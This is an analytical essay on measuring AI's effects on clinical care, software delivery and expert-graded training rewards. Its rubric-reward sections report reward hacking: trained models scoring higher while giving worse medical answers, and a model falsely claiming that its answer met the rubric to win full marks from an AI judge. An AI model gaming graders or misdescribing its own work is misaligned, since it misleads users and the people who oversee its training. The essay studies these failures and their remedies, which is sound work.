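An earlier version of the tool ran only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but in the first month, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with at least one unresolved red warning. The rate was about the same in a comparison group, where the tool ran but clinicians couldn't see its warnings.

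Penda then started a campaign to get clinicians to act on the warnings. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers coached clinicians who rarely followed it. Clinicians also saw how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with that of their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% for those without it.

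Most error reductions were larger after the campaign began, but the evidence that the campaign caused this is weaker than the evidence that the tool reduced errors overall. Penda had also improved the warnings and made the tool faster during the first month, and clinicians had gained practice. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in test-ordering errors was slightly larger before the campaign. To separate these causes, Penda could have given some clinicians the tool without the campaign during the same weeks.

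The campaign also gave clinicians an incentive to clear warnings, which doesn't necessarily improve care. A clinician can clear some warnings by examining the patient again and others by adding a sentence to the notes. However, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it, which suggests they were learning to avoid some problems before the tool pointed them out.

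Better notes made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without, which adds more than an hour to a day with 20 patients. Penda would have to employ more clinicians or let patients wait longer.

All 36 clinicians who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved the quality of their care. But more than a third of those with the tool didn't respond, and self-reports can be wrong. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

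### What happened to the patients

Eight days after each visit, Penda called patients to ask how they felt. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without AI said they weren't feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients didn't answer. The 2025 study therefore couldn't show whether fewer errors in the notes meant healthier patients.

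A second trial at Penda, from April to July 2025, had patients' health as its main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers. The researchers had randomly assigned the officers to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

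The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included cases where the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital care, or was harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted, without knowing whether the clinician had access to AI.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment probably made a difference because clinics' patients were split unevenly between the groups. One busy clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the result is consistent with either a useful benefit or a small harm.

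In the same trial, experts reviewed the written records of 2,000 visits and gave the AI group clearly better ratings for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great with AI. If half the treatment plans without AI earned a certain rating or better, about 63% of those with AI would. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement by a British research centre that supported three of the researchers, reports this result in its title and the lack of a clear effect on patients in its first paragraph.

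The two results could both be correct. The trial may have been too small, because it was designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. If AI reduced failures by 13%, as it did treatment errors in the 2025 study, a trial would need roughly 130,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Many patients also recover from minor illnesses whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in care may prevent few failures.

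Clinicians may also have ignored good advice. This trial offered them no special incentives to use the tool. When experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings, they considered 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians had followed only 20% fully and another 57% in part. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from the tool during the first study, which ended only four days before the trial began. AI may also have improved the notes more than the care.

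### Two groups of physicians in Nigeria

A study in Kano, Nigeria, tested that last possibility by having some of the graders examine the patients themselves. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) followed 660 patients at two clinics. Each patient first saw a community health worker, who wrote a plan for tests and treatment, then received comments from a language model and could revise the plan.

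A physician who had seen neither plan examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, the physician compared the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered patients laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia. Three academic physicians rated some of the plans from the written notes alone.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the AI's comments, and most found the comments helpful. The academic physicians rated the revised plans higher than the original ones. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to these physicians' own plans than the originals were.

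AI led health workers to order fewer unnecessary laboratory tests for malaria but more for urinary infections and anaemia. The tests they ordered with AI would not have found significantly more cases of these conditions.

Abaluck and colleagues also looked at the model's individual recommendations, which averaged 3.75 per patient. Following one was about as likely to move the tests and prescriptions away from the physician's plan as towards it. Health workers accepted about a third of the recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring them closer to the physician's plan. Their review therefore filtered out little of the bad advice, probably because they lacked the knowledge to recognise it.

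The physicians at the clinic weren't always right, so a plan that differed from theirs could have been better. The laboratory tests don't depend on any physician's opinion, and they also showed no consistent benefit. The study is a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, and it tested a prototype with staff less highly trained than Penda's, so it doesn't prove that Penda's tool failed to improve care. But the physicians who rated Penda's visits also saw only the notes, and in Kano AI looked best when judged from the notes alone.

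### More code from software firms

Software companies keep detailed records of their work, so researchers can measure developers' output without graders. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports the combined results of three randomized trials at companies, with a total of 4,867 developers. Developers with access to an assistant that suggested code completed 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers used it more and gained more. The researchers warned that the estimate was uncertain and that results differed between trials.

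If developers in the company trials worked the same hours on tasks of the same size, completing 26% more tasks meant spending about 21% less time on each. METR's 2025 trial found 19% more time per task. Both results can be right, because METR's developers had worked on their projects for years, and less experienced developers gained most in the company trials. The company trials also counted completed tasks, while METR timed a list of tasks fixed in advance.

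Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed work closer to the point where it reaches customers. They used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, supplied the records. The firms adopted AI at different times, and nobody randomized the dates, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome at firms that adopted AI with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet or never did. The difference between the two changes measures the effect of AI, provided that both groups would have followed the same trend without it.

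That condition might not hold, because a firm that adopts AI early may have just hired an ambitious head of engineering who would have increased output anyway. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials took, which probably had little to do with how fast a firm was growing. This is plausible, but it protects against bias less well than random assignment would.

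They estimated separate effects for assistants, which suggest code, and for agents:

| Measure | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, could be chance | +30% |
| Saved changes (commits) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, could be chance | +23% |
| Issues resolved | Small rise, could be chance | Small rise, could be chance |

The number of resolved issues measures delivery better than the other three measures, because an issue counts as resolved only when the code is in use. For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues. Completion of whole projects and features also showed no clear change. The firms may therefore have delivered somewhat more, but not in proportion to the extra code.

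The result doesn't seem to come from developers taking on larger issues once they had AI. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no sign that the average predicted time had risen. Employees who ignored the new tools can't explain the result either, because they would lower the estimates for both code and issues, and code still rose clearly. A limited supply of issues could matter more, because developers can resolve only the requests they receive.

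Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment either, so there is little sign that firms used the time saved to do the same work with fewer people.

### Work that moves to the reviewer

Chen and Stratton attribute much of the gap between code written and software delivered to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

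Code review can hold up a team when agents increase the number of changes. Suppose five developers together submit 20 changes a week, and a senior colleague spends two hours reviewing each one, which fills her 40-hour week. With agents, the developers submit 25. If each review still takes two hours, she gets through 20 and the backlog grows by five a week. If each review takes two and a half hours because the code has more problems, she gets through only 16, so the team delivers 20% less than before despite submitting 25% more.

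The team could ask the developers to spend some of the time they save reviewing each other's work. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review, and now takes five and three. The total falls from ten hours to eight, so the team can deliver 25% more once it shares out the reviewing. This works only if the other developers know enough to find the mistakes. In a large, old codebase, perhaps only two people do, and their time is often the most valuable.

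In this example, the developer who writes the code saves three of eight hours, or 38%, while the team saves 20%. A survey of developers or a study that timed only the writing would report 38%. Even METR's 2025 trial, which counted time spent on corrections after review, left out the reviewers' time. A training reward that counts review time would also omit other reviewers' time if it covered only the person who made the request.

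MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but projects increased by only 50% and releases by 30%. At the highest figure, each release involved roughly twice as much coding activity as before. The researchers think human work later in the process limits how much of the extra code reaches users.

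If writing code takes a quarter of the time between an idea and its release, doubling the speed of writing shortens the whole process by only an eighth. Besides reviewing the code, somebody still has to decide what to build, test it with customers and prepare the release.

Releasing more apps doesn't necessarily create more value. According to MIT Sloan, developers who adopted AI released more apps, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. Some of the apps may have been poor, or good apps may have competed for the same users. Downloads also depend on advertising and may take months to grow, so they can understate a new app's value.

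### Missing facts and moving units

Grades are unreliable when the grader lacks a fact that determines whether the work is good. The graders at BCG didn't know which brand was correct, and the academic physicians in Kano hadn't seen the patient. Adding graders wouldn't have helped, because they would have lacked the same facts. AI makes this problem worse when it improves the writing more than the content, because a grader who can't check the content has to rely on the writing.

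Counts can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, although they don't depend on anyone's taste. Developers can split one pull request into two, or submit code that waits weeks for review. Counting something closer to the final result avoids these problems but brings in other influences. At Penda, 12.3% of patients sought care elsewhere when the clinician had prescribed only appropriate medicines, compared with 7.9% when some were inappropriate. A clinic that judged its staff by how many patients stayed would therefore reward needless prescriptions. Serious outcomes such as deaths are harder to misread, but they are so rare in primary care that Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest change would require more than 100,000 patients.

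Grading and counting also need different remedies. A grader needs the missing fact, which may require only an answer key or a second examination of every patient. A count needs a unit that AI can't change, and it has to continue until the work is in use and include the hours of everyone who handled it. The Kano study came closest to combining the two approaches, which required a physician and a laboratory. Without them, the researchers would have had no reason to doubt the health workers' satisfaction or the academics' better ratings.

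## Using expert grades as training rewards

Training a model on expert judgement requires an automated grader, because experts can't grade every output produced in training. In one study, human experts preferred the trained model's work. In other experiments, the grader's score rose while the answers got worse by physicians' criteria, either because the grader made consistent mistakes or because its rubric rewarded the wrong things.

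### From expert judgement to a reward

Experts can rank deliverables, and developers then train a reward model to give higher scores to the ones experts preferred. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that this takes many comparisons and that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length.

Alternatively, experts can write a rubric for each request, and an AI judge then scores the model's answers against it. With either method, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

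Training requires too much grading for human experts to do. In a small training run in *Autorubric* (2026), a model wrote eight answers to each of 32 requests at every step, or 12,800 answers over 50 steps. An AI judge graded them for about $12. At GDPval's pace of an hour or more per comparison, grading them would take over six working years of expert time, although these answers were probably quicker to grade than GDPval's deliverables.

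Experts can write criteria for an AI judge to apply instead of grading responses themselves. In OpenAI's HealthBench, an AI judge applies about 48,000 criteria that clinicians wrote for 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but other researchers have also used its criteria as training rewards.

### A dose of bicarbonate

Gunjal and colleagues calculate the reward for an answer as

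reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. In their experiments, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous.

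Suppose a model writes two answers. One shows the calculation in detail and recommends the full 780 mEq. The other omits the calculation, recommends about 150 mEq, and explains why more would be risky.

| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with working | Safe dose, no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
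| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | Half | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Half | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 5.3. A strict judge gives the dangerous answer 1.7 points (32%) and the safe one 2.6 points (49%). A lenient judge that accepts the two half-met criteria gives the dangerous answer 2.7 points (51%), so training would favour it.

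Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. They used this method to train a small model on part of HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 other conversations. The model scored 34.8% when clinicians wrote the rubrics, 35.9% when an AI model wrote them from a reference answer, and 32.0% when an AI model wrote them without one. It scored 23.9% when the judge had no rubric.

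Some of this gain may reflect GPT-4o-mini's biases, because it both assigned the training rewards and graded the trained models. But training on science rubrics also improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by up to 7% compared with training on ratings without a rubric. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, so the judge's biases can't explain that improvement.

### Gains on professional work

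In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts compared research plans from a model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, though the average grade rose only modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

Results on professional documents rely more on AI judges. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi-K2.7, an openly available model, on 1,465 tasks with expert-written rubrics. The tasks involve long documents from ten fields, including law, insurance and construction. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of expert-written data.

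On 100 new document tasks, the share of answers that met every criterion rose from 11.0% to 24.5%. The answers didn't get longer, so length doesn't explain the improvement.

The researchers also tested the model on GDPval's 220 public tasks, which require finished files. Its average rubric score rose from 0.571 to 0.746, as graded by GPT-5.4 Mini, which had also awarded the training rewards. Most of the rise came from a drop in the number of tasks that scored zero, from 54 to 10. Among tasks that earned any points, the average rose only from about 0.76 to 0.78. Training made the model much more likely to produce something useful, but there is little sign that its typical deliverable improved.

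It is also unclear whether the rubric rewards caused the rise in the GDPval score. In the first round of training, which used no rewards, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote feedback on earlier attempts, and the model learned to answer as it would have if it had seen the feedback. That round raised the score to 0.742. It then fell to 0.703 after one round of rubric rewards and recovered to 0.746 after another. But on the document tasks, nearly all the improvement came with the first round of rubric rewards.

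*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) also reports GDPval rubric scores instead of comparisons with human work. Neither study shows whether professionals would prefer the trained models' deliverables. Having experts compare deliverables from before and after training would answer this.

### How often a grader is right

Pairs of GDPval's experts agreed about 71% of the time, and its automated grader agreed with an expert about 66% of the time. These rates roughly indicate how often an expert or the grader is right.

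Suppose every comparison has a correct verdict, and each expert gives it with probability a. If verdicts are yes-or-no and errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71.

This is the same as (2a − 1)² = 2 × 0.71 − 1 = 0.42. Taking the square root gives 2a − 1 = 0.648, so each expert is right about 82% of the time (a ≈ 0.82).

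If the automated grader is right with probability b, its agreement with an expert is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.66,

which is the same as (2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.32. Dividing by 0.648 gives 2b − 1 = 0.494, so the grader is right about 75% of the time.

Graders can also call a tie, which the yes-or-no calculation leaves out. Under GDPval's scoring of ties, random verdicts agree about 56% of the time instead of 50%, so the observed 71% is weaker evidence of accuracy than the calculation suggests. In the extreme case, two graders who called every comparison a tie would always agree but provide no information about quality.

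Shared biases can matter even more. Suppose attractive formatting misleads both experts in the same 20% of comparisons, and their errors are independent in the rest. The same 71% agreement would then mean each expert is right only about 61% of the time. The automated grader may share the experts' biases and have others, such as a preference for output from similar models.

Some comparisons may have no correct verdict because two good professionals want different things. In those cases, the calculation measures how well a grader predicts the more common preference.

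### Errors that average out and errors that training finds

More verdicts can make up for random errors. If three experts are each right 82% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 91% of the time.

Training also averages over many verdicts. A grader that is right 75% of the time still favours the better deliverable, but the average difference in its verdicts is only about half the true one. When two deliverables are close in quality, this grader needs roughly four times as many verdicts as a perfect grader to detect the difference as reliably, and a single expert would need about 2.4 times as many as a perfect grader. Because AI verdicts cost little, random error mainly makes training slower.

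Collecting more verdicts doesn't reduce systematic errors, and training makes them more common. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using medical and scientific questions. They trained one set of models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading AI models then checked the judges' verdicts.

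Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited during training, the share that all three panel members rejected, weighted by importance, rose from 39% to 65%.

The share stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge, which agreed with the panel on 92% of medical criteria. Agreement measured on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of how a grader will perform once a model has trained against it.

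The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to mark a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one of its two requirements, as in the bicarbonate example. Judges also gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, or for raising the right topic without making the specific point.

### Higher scores and worse answers

A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. The panel models chose the later answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but the earlier answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

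The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead, so experts who write rubrics could easily create the same imbalance.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to measuring expert judgement. Researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, then graded it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the usual criteria, which cover many details of each case, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written about the most important decisions. Physicians set the standard but didn't read the answers, because an AI judge applied both sets of criteria.

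After training, the model wrote four times as much. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that advice to seek care not be buried in the text. In another case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before telling the user to call an ambulance.

The answers' length was more a result of the problem than its cause. When the researchers shortened the answers by 42%, the score on the physicians' criteria didn't recover. They also edited the untrained model's answers to see which changes affected the reward. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about as much as that deletion did.

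The same method worked better for creative and practical writing, where AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model in at least 98% of comparisons. A weak paragraph lowers an essay's quality about as much as a strong one raises it, but in medicine no amount of useful detail makes up for the wrong decision.

A model can also earn rewards by claiming to have met the rubric. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a model imitate answers written to satisfy the rubrics, then trained it on science questions. When asked for a physics derivation, the model described one without giving it, and claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to another model's answer that worked through the equations.

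Late in training, about three-quarters of the model's answers contained such claims. When the researchers told the same judge to ignore them, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

AI graders of research reports make related mistakes. In one case from *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), an AI judge preferred a report four times as long as its rival because of its structure, although the shorter report relied on the authoritative source. In another, a judge praised a report for precise figures such as a "60.82% power reduction" while acknowledging that its citations might be fictional. These were tests of judges, not training runs, but training a model on such verdicts would encourage it to invent precise figures.

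### Repairing the grader and the rubric

The simplest remedy is to use a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, this reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.3 points to about one point on the seven-point scale. But a stronger judge can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important.

Finer criteria make a judge's task easier. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues that they also show which requirement a model failed. Splitting "shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose" into two criteria would prevent the judge from passing a response that does only one of them. But if each criterion earns its own points, a model can earn points on the easy ones while skipping the hard ones.

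*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses this by grouping related criteria. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the score on the usual ones. This recovered only part of the loss, since the untrained model scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. Judges often accept a compound criterion when an answer meets only half of it, so it may be safest to have them check each criterion separately and let a program award the group's points.

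Adding more graders helps if they make different mistakes. If three independent graders are each right 75% of the time, their majority verdict will be right 84% of the time. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, with almost the same proportion of each type. A panel of AI judges may therefore make many of the same mistakes.

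A second grader can also help detect when a model is exploiting the judge that sets its rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a stronger judge from another company's model family to regrade the answers every 20 training steps. A growing gap between the two judges' scores suggests exploitation, but this check misses exploits that work on both judges.

Developers can deliberately look for weaknesses in their rubrics. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an AI adversary searches for answers that score higher than they should, and the system then adds criteria for what those answers left out. On a professional version of HealthBench that adjusts scores for length, the full method scored 18.6 points higher than a simpler one on difficult tasks and 2.8 points higher on typical ones. The full method also improved the instructions for writing rubrics, so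 the adversary may not account for the whole gain.

Fresh expert checks are the best protection against biases that AI judges share. They are too slow to supply every reward but practical as an occasional test. About 300 independent expert comparisons would measure a win rate to within six percentage points. At an hour each, they would take one expert about two months, or eight experts about a week. Checks during training matter more than a single check at the end. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

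Experts should also check the criteria used for grading. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), researchers trained a model to write criteria that separate better answers from worse ones. After this training, the model's criteria matched experts' criteria less often, but its accuracy at predicting preferences barely changed, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the decline.

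Finally, graders can look for evidence instead of trusting a description. Wang and colleagues required a judge to quote the text that met each criterion, and checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. For files, a grader would have to open the spreadsheet and recalculate its totals, or rotate the 3D model. Most of the evidence for this comes from failures, such as the Remote Labor Index judge that accepted an attractive picture of a bathroom without inspecting the model behind it. No published experiment has trained models on professional files with and without such a grader, then asked experts to compare the results.

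### What expert criteria add, and what they can't see

Despite these problems, expert-derived rewards cover qualities that automatic tests miss. An expert can write criteria for missing documentation, a research plan that nobody could follow or an urgent warning in the wrong place, none of which a unit test can detect. Where part of the work has a checkable answer, developers can combine expert-derived rewards with automatic tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a study in which the combination worked better than either alone.

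Even a perfectly accurate grade of a finished deliverable doesn't measure how much time the user spends on it. A parent needs about eight minutes to read a 10,900-character reply about a feverish baby. Adjusting scores for length, as the professional version of HealthBench does, accounts for this only roughly, because a short answer can also take a long time to understand or correct.

The grade also leaves out the questions a model asked or should have asked. Suppose a client wants a lease reviewed but hasn't mentioned that she plans to sell the business. A model that guesses and writes a polished memo can score well on a rubric written from the same request, while one that stops to ask about her plans scores zero because it has produced no memo. If every training task demands a deliverable straight away, training will make useful questions less likely.

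Grades also don't capture how easy the work is to check. Two sales reports can contain the same correct figures and receive the same grade, even if one links every figure to a row in the ledger and the other gives only totals. The analyst who has to sign the report might check the first in 20 minutes and need two hours for the second. A rubric could award points for the links, but only a record of her work could show whether they saved her any time.

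## Training for the joint outcome

A reward that made an AI a better collaborator would score the joint outcome, the result a person and an AI achieve together, taking into account the person's time, review and corrections. Nobody can measure this for every output in a training run, so developers need a substitute that is easier to record. Each substitute leaves out part of the joint outcome, and a model can often score higher by doing worse on that part.

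### Five candidate rewards

Suppose an analyst tries two AI assistants on the quarterly sales report. Assistant A writes a polished report straight away. She skims it and sends it unchanged to the sales director. He notices that it describes a collapse in northern sales, but the largest customer had only moved to another team, and he spends an hour and a half sorting this out. Assistant B first asks whether any customers have changed teams. She answers, and it writes a report that links every figure to the ledger. She checks the figures and rewrites two sentences.

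| Candidate reward | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's rating out of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted without changes | Yes | No |
| Words edited | 0 | 40 |
| Analyst's time until she accepts the report | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Director's time afterwards | 90 minutes | 15 minutes |

Everything recorded before the report reaches the director favours assistant A. With his time included, A's report takes 120 minutes and B's takes 75.

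The user's rating measures how satisfied she is at the time, so a model can raise it by agreeing with her or sounding confident. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so they might have given high ratings to a tool that was wasting their time. Training compares each output's score with the average, so an error that shifts every score by the same amount would do no harm, but an error that depends on what the model does would, for example if users notice how fast it writes a long block of code but forget how long they spent correcting it. Becker and colleagues asked each developer for one overall estimate, so their trial can't show how well ratings of individual outputs would track the time saved.

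Acceptance records whether the user keeps the output. A coding model can raise its acceptance rate by offering only short, obvious suggestions. Suppose a programmer accepts 44 of 100 suggestions, and each one she accepts saves two minutes while each one she rejects wastes half a minute. Overall, she saves an hour. A more cautious model makes 20 suggestions, and she accepts 18 that save half a minute each. Its acceptance rate is 90%, but after the time lost on the two rejections, it saves her only eight minutes. In METR's trial, developers often had to rework the suggestions they accepted. Acceptance is an even less reliable measure of usefulness when users can't judge the work. The health workers in Kano were only slightly better than chance at choosing the AI recommendations that matched a physician's plan.

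The amount of editing is how much of a draft changes before somebody uses it. A model can reduce it by making mistakes that nobody notices. It is also a poor guide to effort, since renaming a function can change 200 lines in seconds, while an analyst can spend two hours tracing figures and change nothing. It doesn't show how serious the faults were either. In one case, METR estimated that fixing a fault in a change's core functionality would take less time than fixing another change's poor formatting, tests and documentation.

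Total human time to an accepted result includes writing the request, waiting, reading and correcting. A model can reduce this time with output convincing enough that the user stops checking it. The consultants who used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand finished sooner and were wrong more often. A reward for saving time therefore needs a separate check that the result is good enough.

Effects on later reviewers include the time colleagues spend on the work and the faults they find. At software firms, reviews took longer after developers adopted agents, and the other four measures do not include this extra time. But a model rewarded for short reviews could score well by producing changes that nobody reviews. Most of the agents' pull requests that Duma and colleagues studied had no record of human review, and such a reward would give all of these the highest score. Some faults also appear only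 months later, after training has ended.

The best of these options combines the total time spent by everyone who handles the work with an independent check of quality. It is also the hardest to record, so researchers have tried to simulate parts of it.

### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply according to how the conversation is likely to continue. A second AI model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The researchers score each conversation as

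task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

Task success is scored by comparing the final document, program or answer with a reference. Tokens are the fragments of words that the user reads and writes, and λ is the penalty per token. An AI judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The reward for a reply is its average score over the simulated conversations.

In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained model asked about the details first. A reward for immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. A reward for immediate task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. A reward that included the next two or three turns scored the question higher, because the user's answer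 led to a correct program.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. They had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with the trained model, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People were also 15.6% faster with it than with the model instructed to ask questions, which one participant said "asked me the same questions over and over."

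These results matter because they come from people and because time and satisfaction improved together. However, no outside expert graded the documents. The researchers also paid participants $10 per conversation regardless of length, which gave them a reason to finish quickly. The time saved was about three minutes, and conversations averaged 28 minutes.

Flattery may also be a less reliable way to get high ratings than it seems. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything."

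Training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%, though it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%.

### Credit for each turn and a price on effort

The outcome of a conversation may not show which reply was responsible for it. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem by giving a model up to ten rounds to write a function or web page with a simulated colleague, who can see the finished reference version and answers questions about it. On the programming tasks, talking to the colleague raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 6.9% to 22.4% before any training.

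During training, a second model, which also sees the reference, scores each turn. This raised success to 40.4%, compared with 34.4% when training used only the results of whole conversations. But the reward doesn't count rounds, so the model isn't penalized for asking ten questions instead of one. A real colleague would object to ten questions, and usually has no finished version to consult.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, infer a reward for each turn from the final outcome. They report better training results in mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical recommendations.

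A newer method does count the user's effort. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a model to write a draft, predict the user's reply and revise up to three times before showing anything. The simulated user's actual reply to each draft teaches the model to predict better. The reward is

task score − 0.01 × effort,

where effort runs from 0 to 1. Half of it depends on the number of turns, 40% on the length of the assistant's messages and 10% on the length of the user's.

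The penalty for even the most laborious conversation is therefore equal to only one percentage point of task score. It can still matter, because the algorithm compares several conversations about the same task and scales the differences between them. If every conversation solves the problem, they differ only in effort, so training makes the less laborious ones more likely.

This method reached 79.6% on mathematics problems, compared with 74.1% for ordinary training on the same reward. In coding, the gain was only about two points, less than the standard error of either score. Training the model to predict replies reduced the number of messages users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

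Ordinary training produced the shortest conversations in coding and writing because the model stopped after its first program or draft, even when the program failed its tests. When Zeng and colleagues encouraged the model to keep asking questions, its task scores fell in all three fields.

The researchers haven't tested the method with people. Their effort measure also leaves out the hidden drafts, though a real user would have to wait while the model wrote them.

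### How closely simulated users match people

A simulated user is usually a language model given a goal and told to act like a person. It can answer thousands of drafts overnight. It can also show how several replies to the same message would turn out, whereas a real user can react to a message for the first time only once.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how simulated users differ from people. They had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. Their 0-to-100 index averages six comparisons, including how users phrase requests, react to errors and rate the service. The best simulator scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

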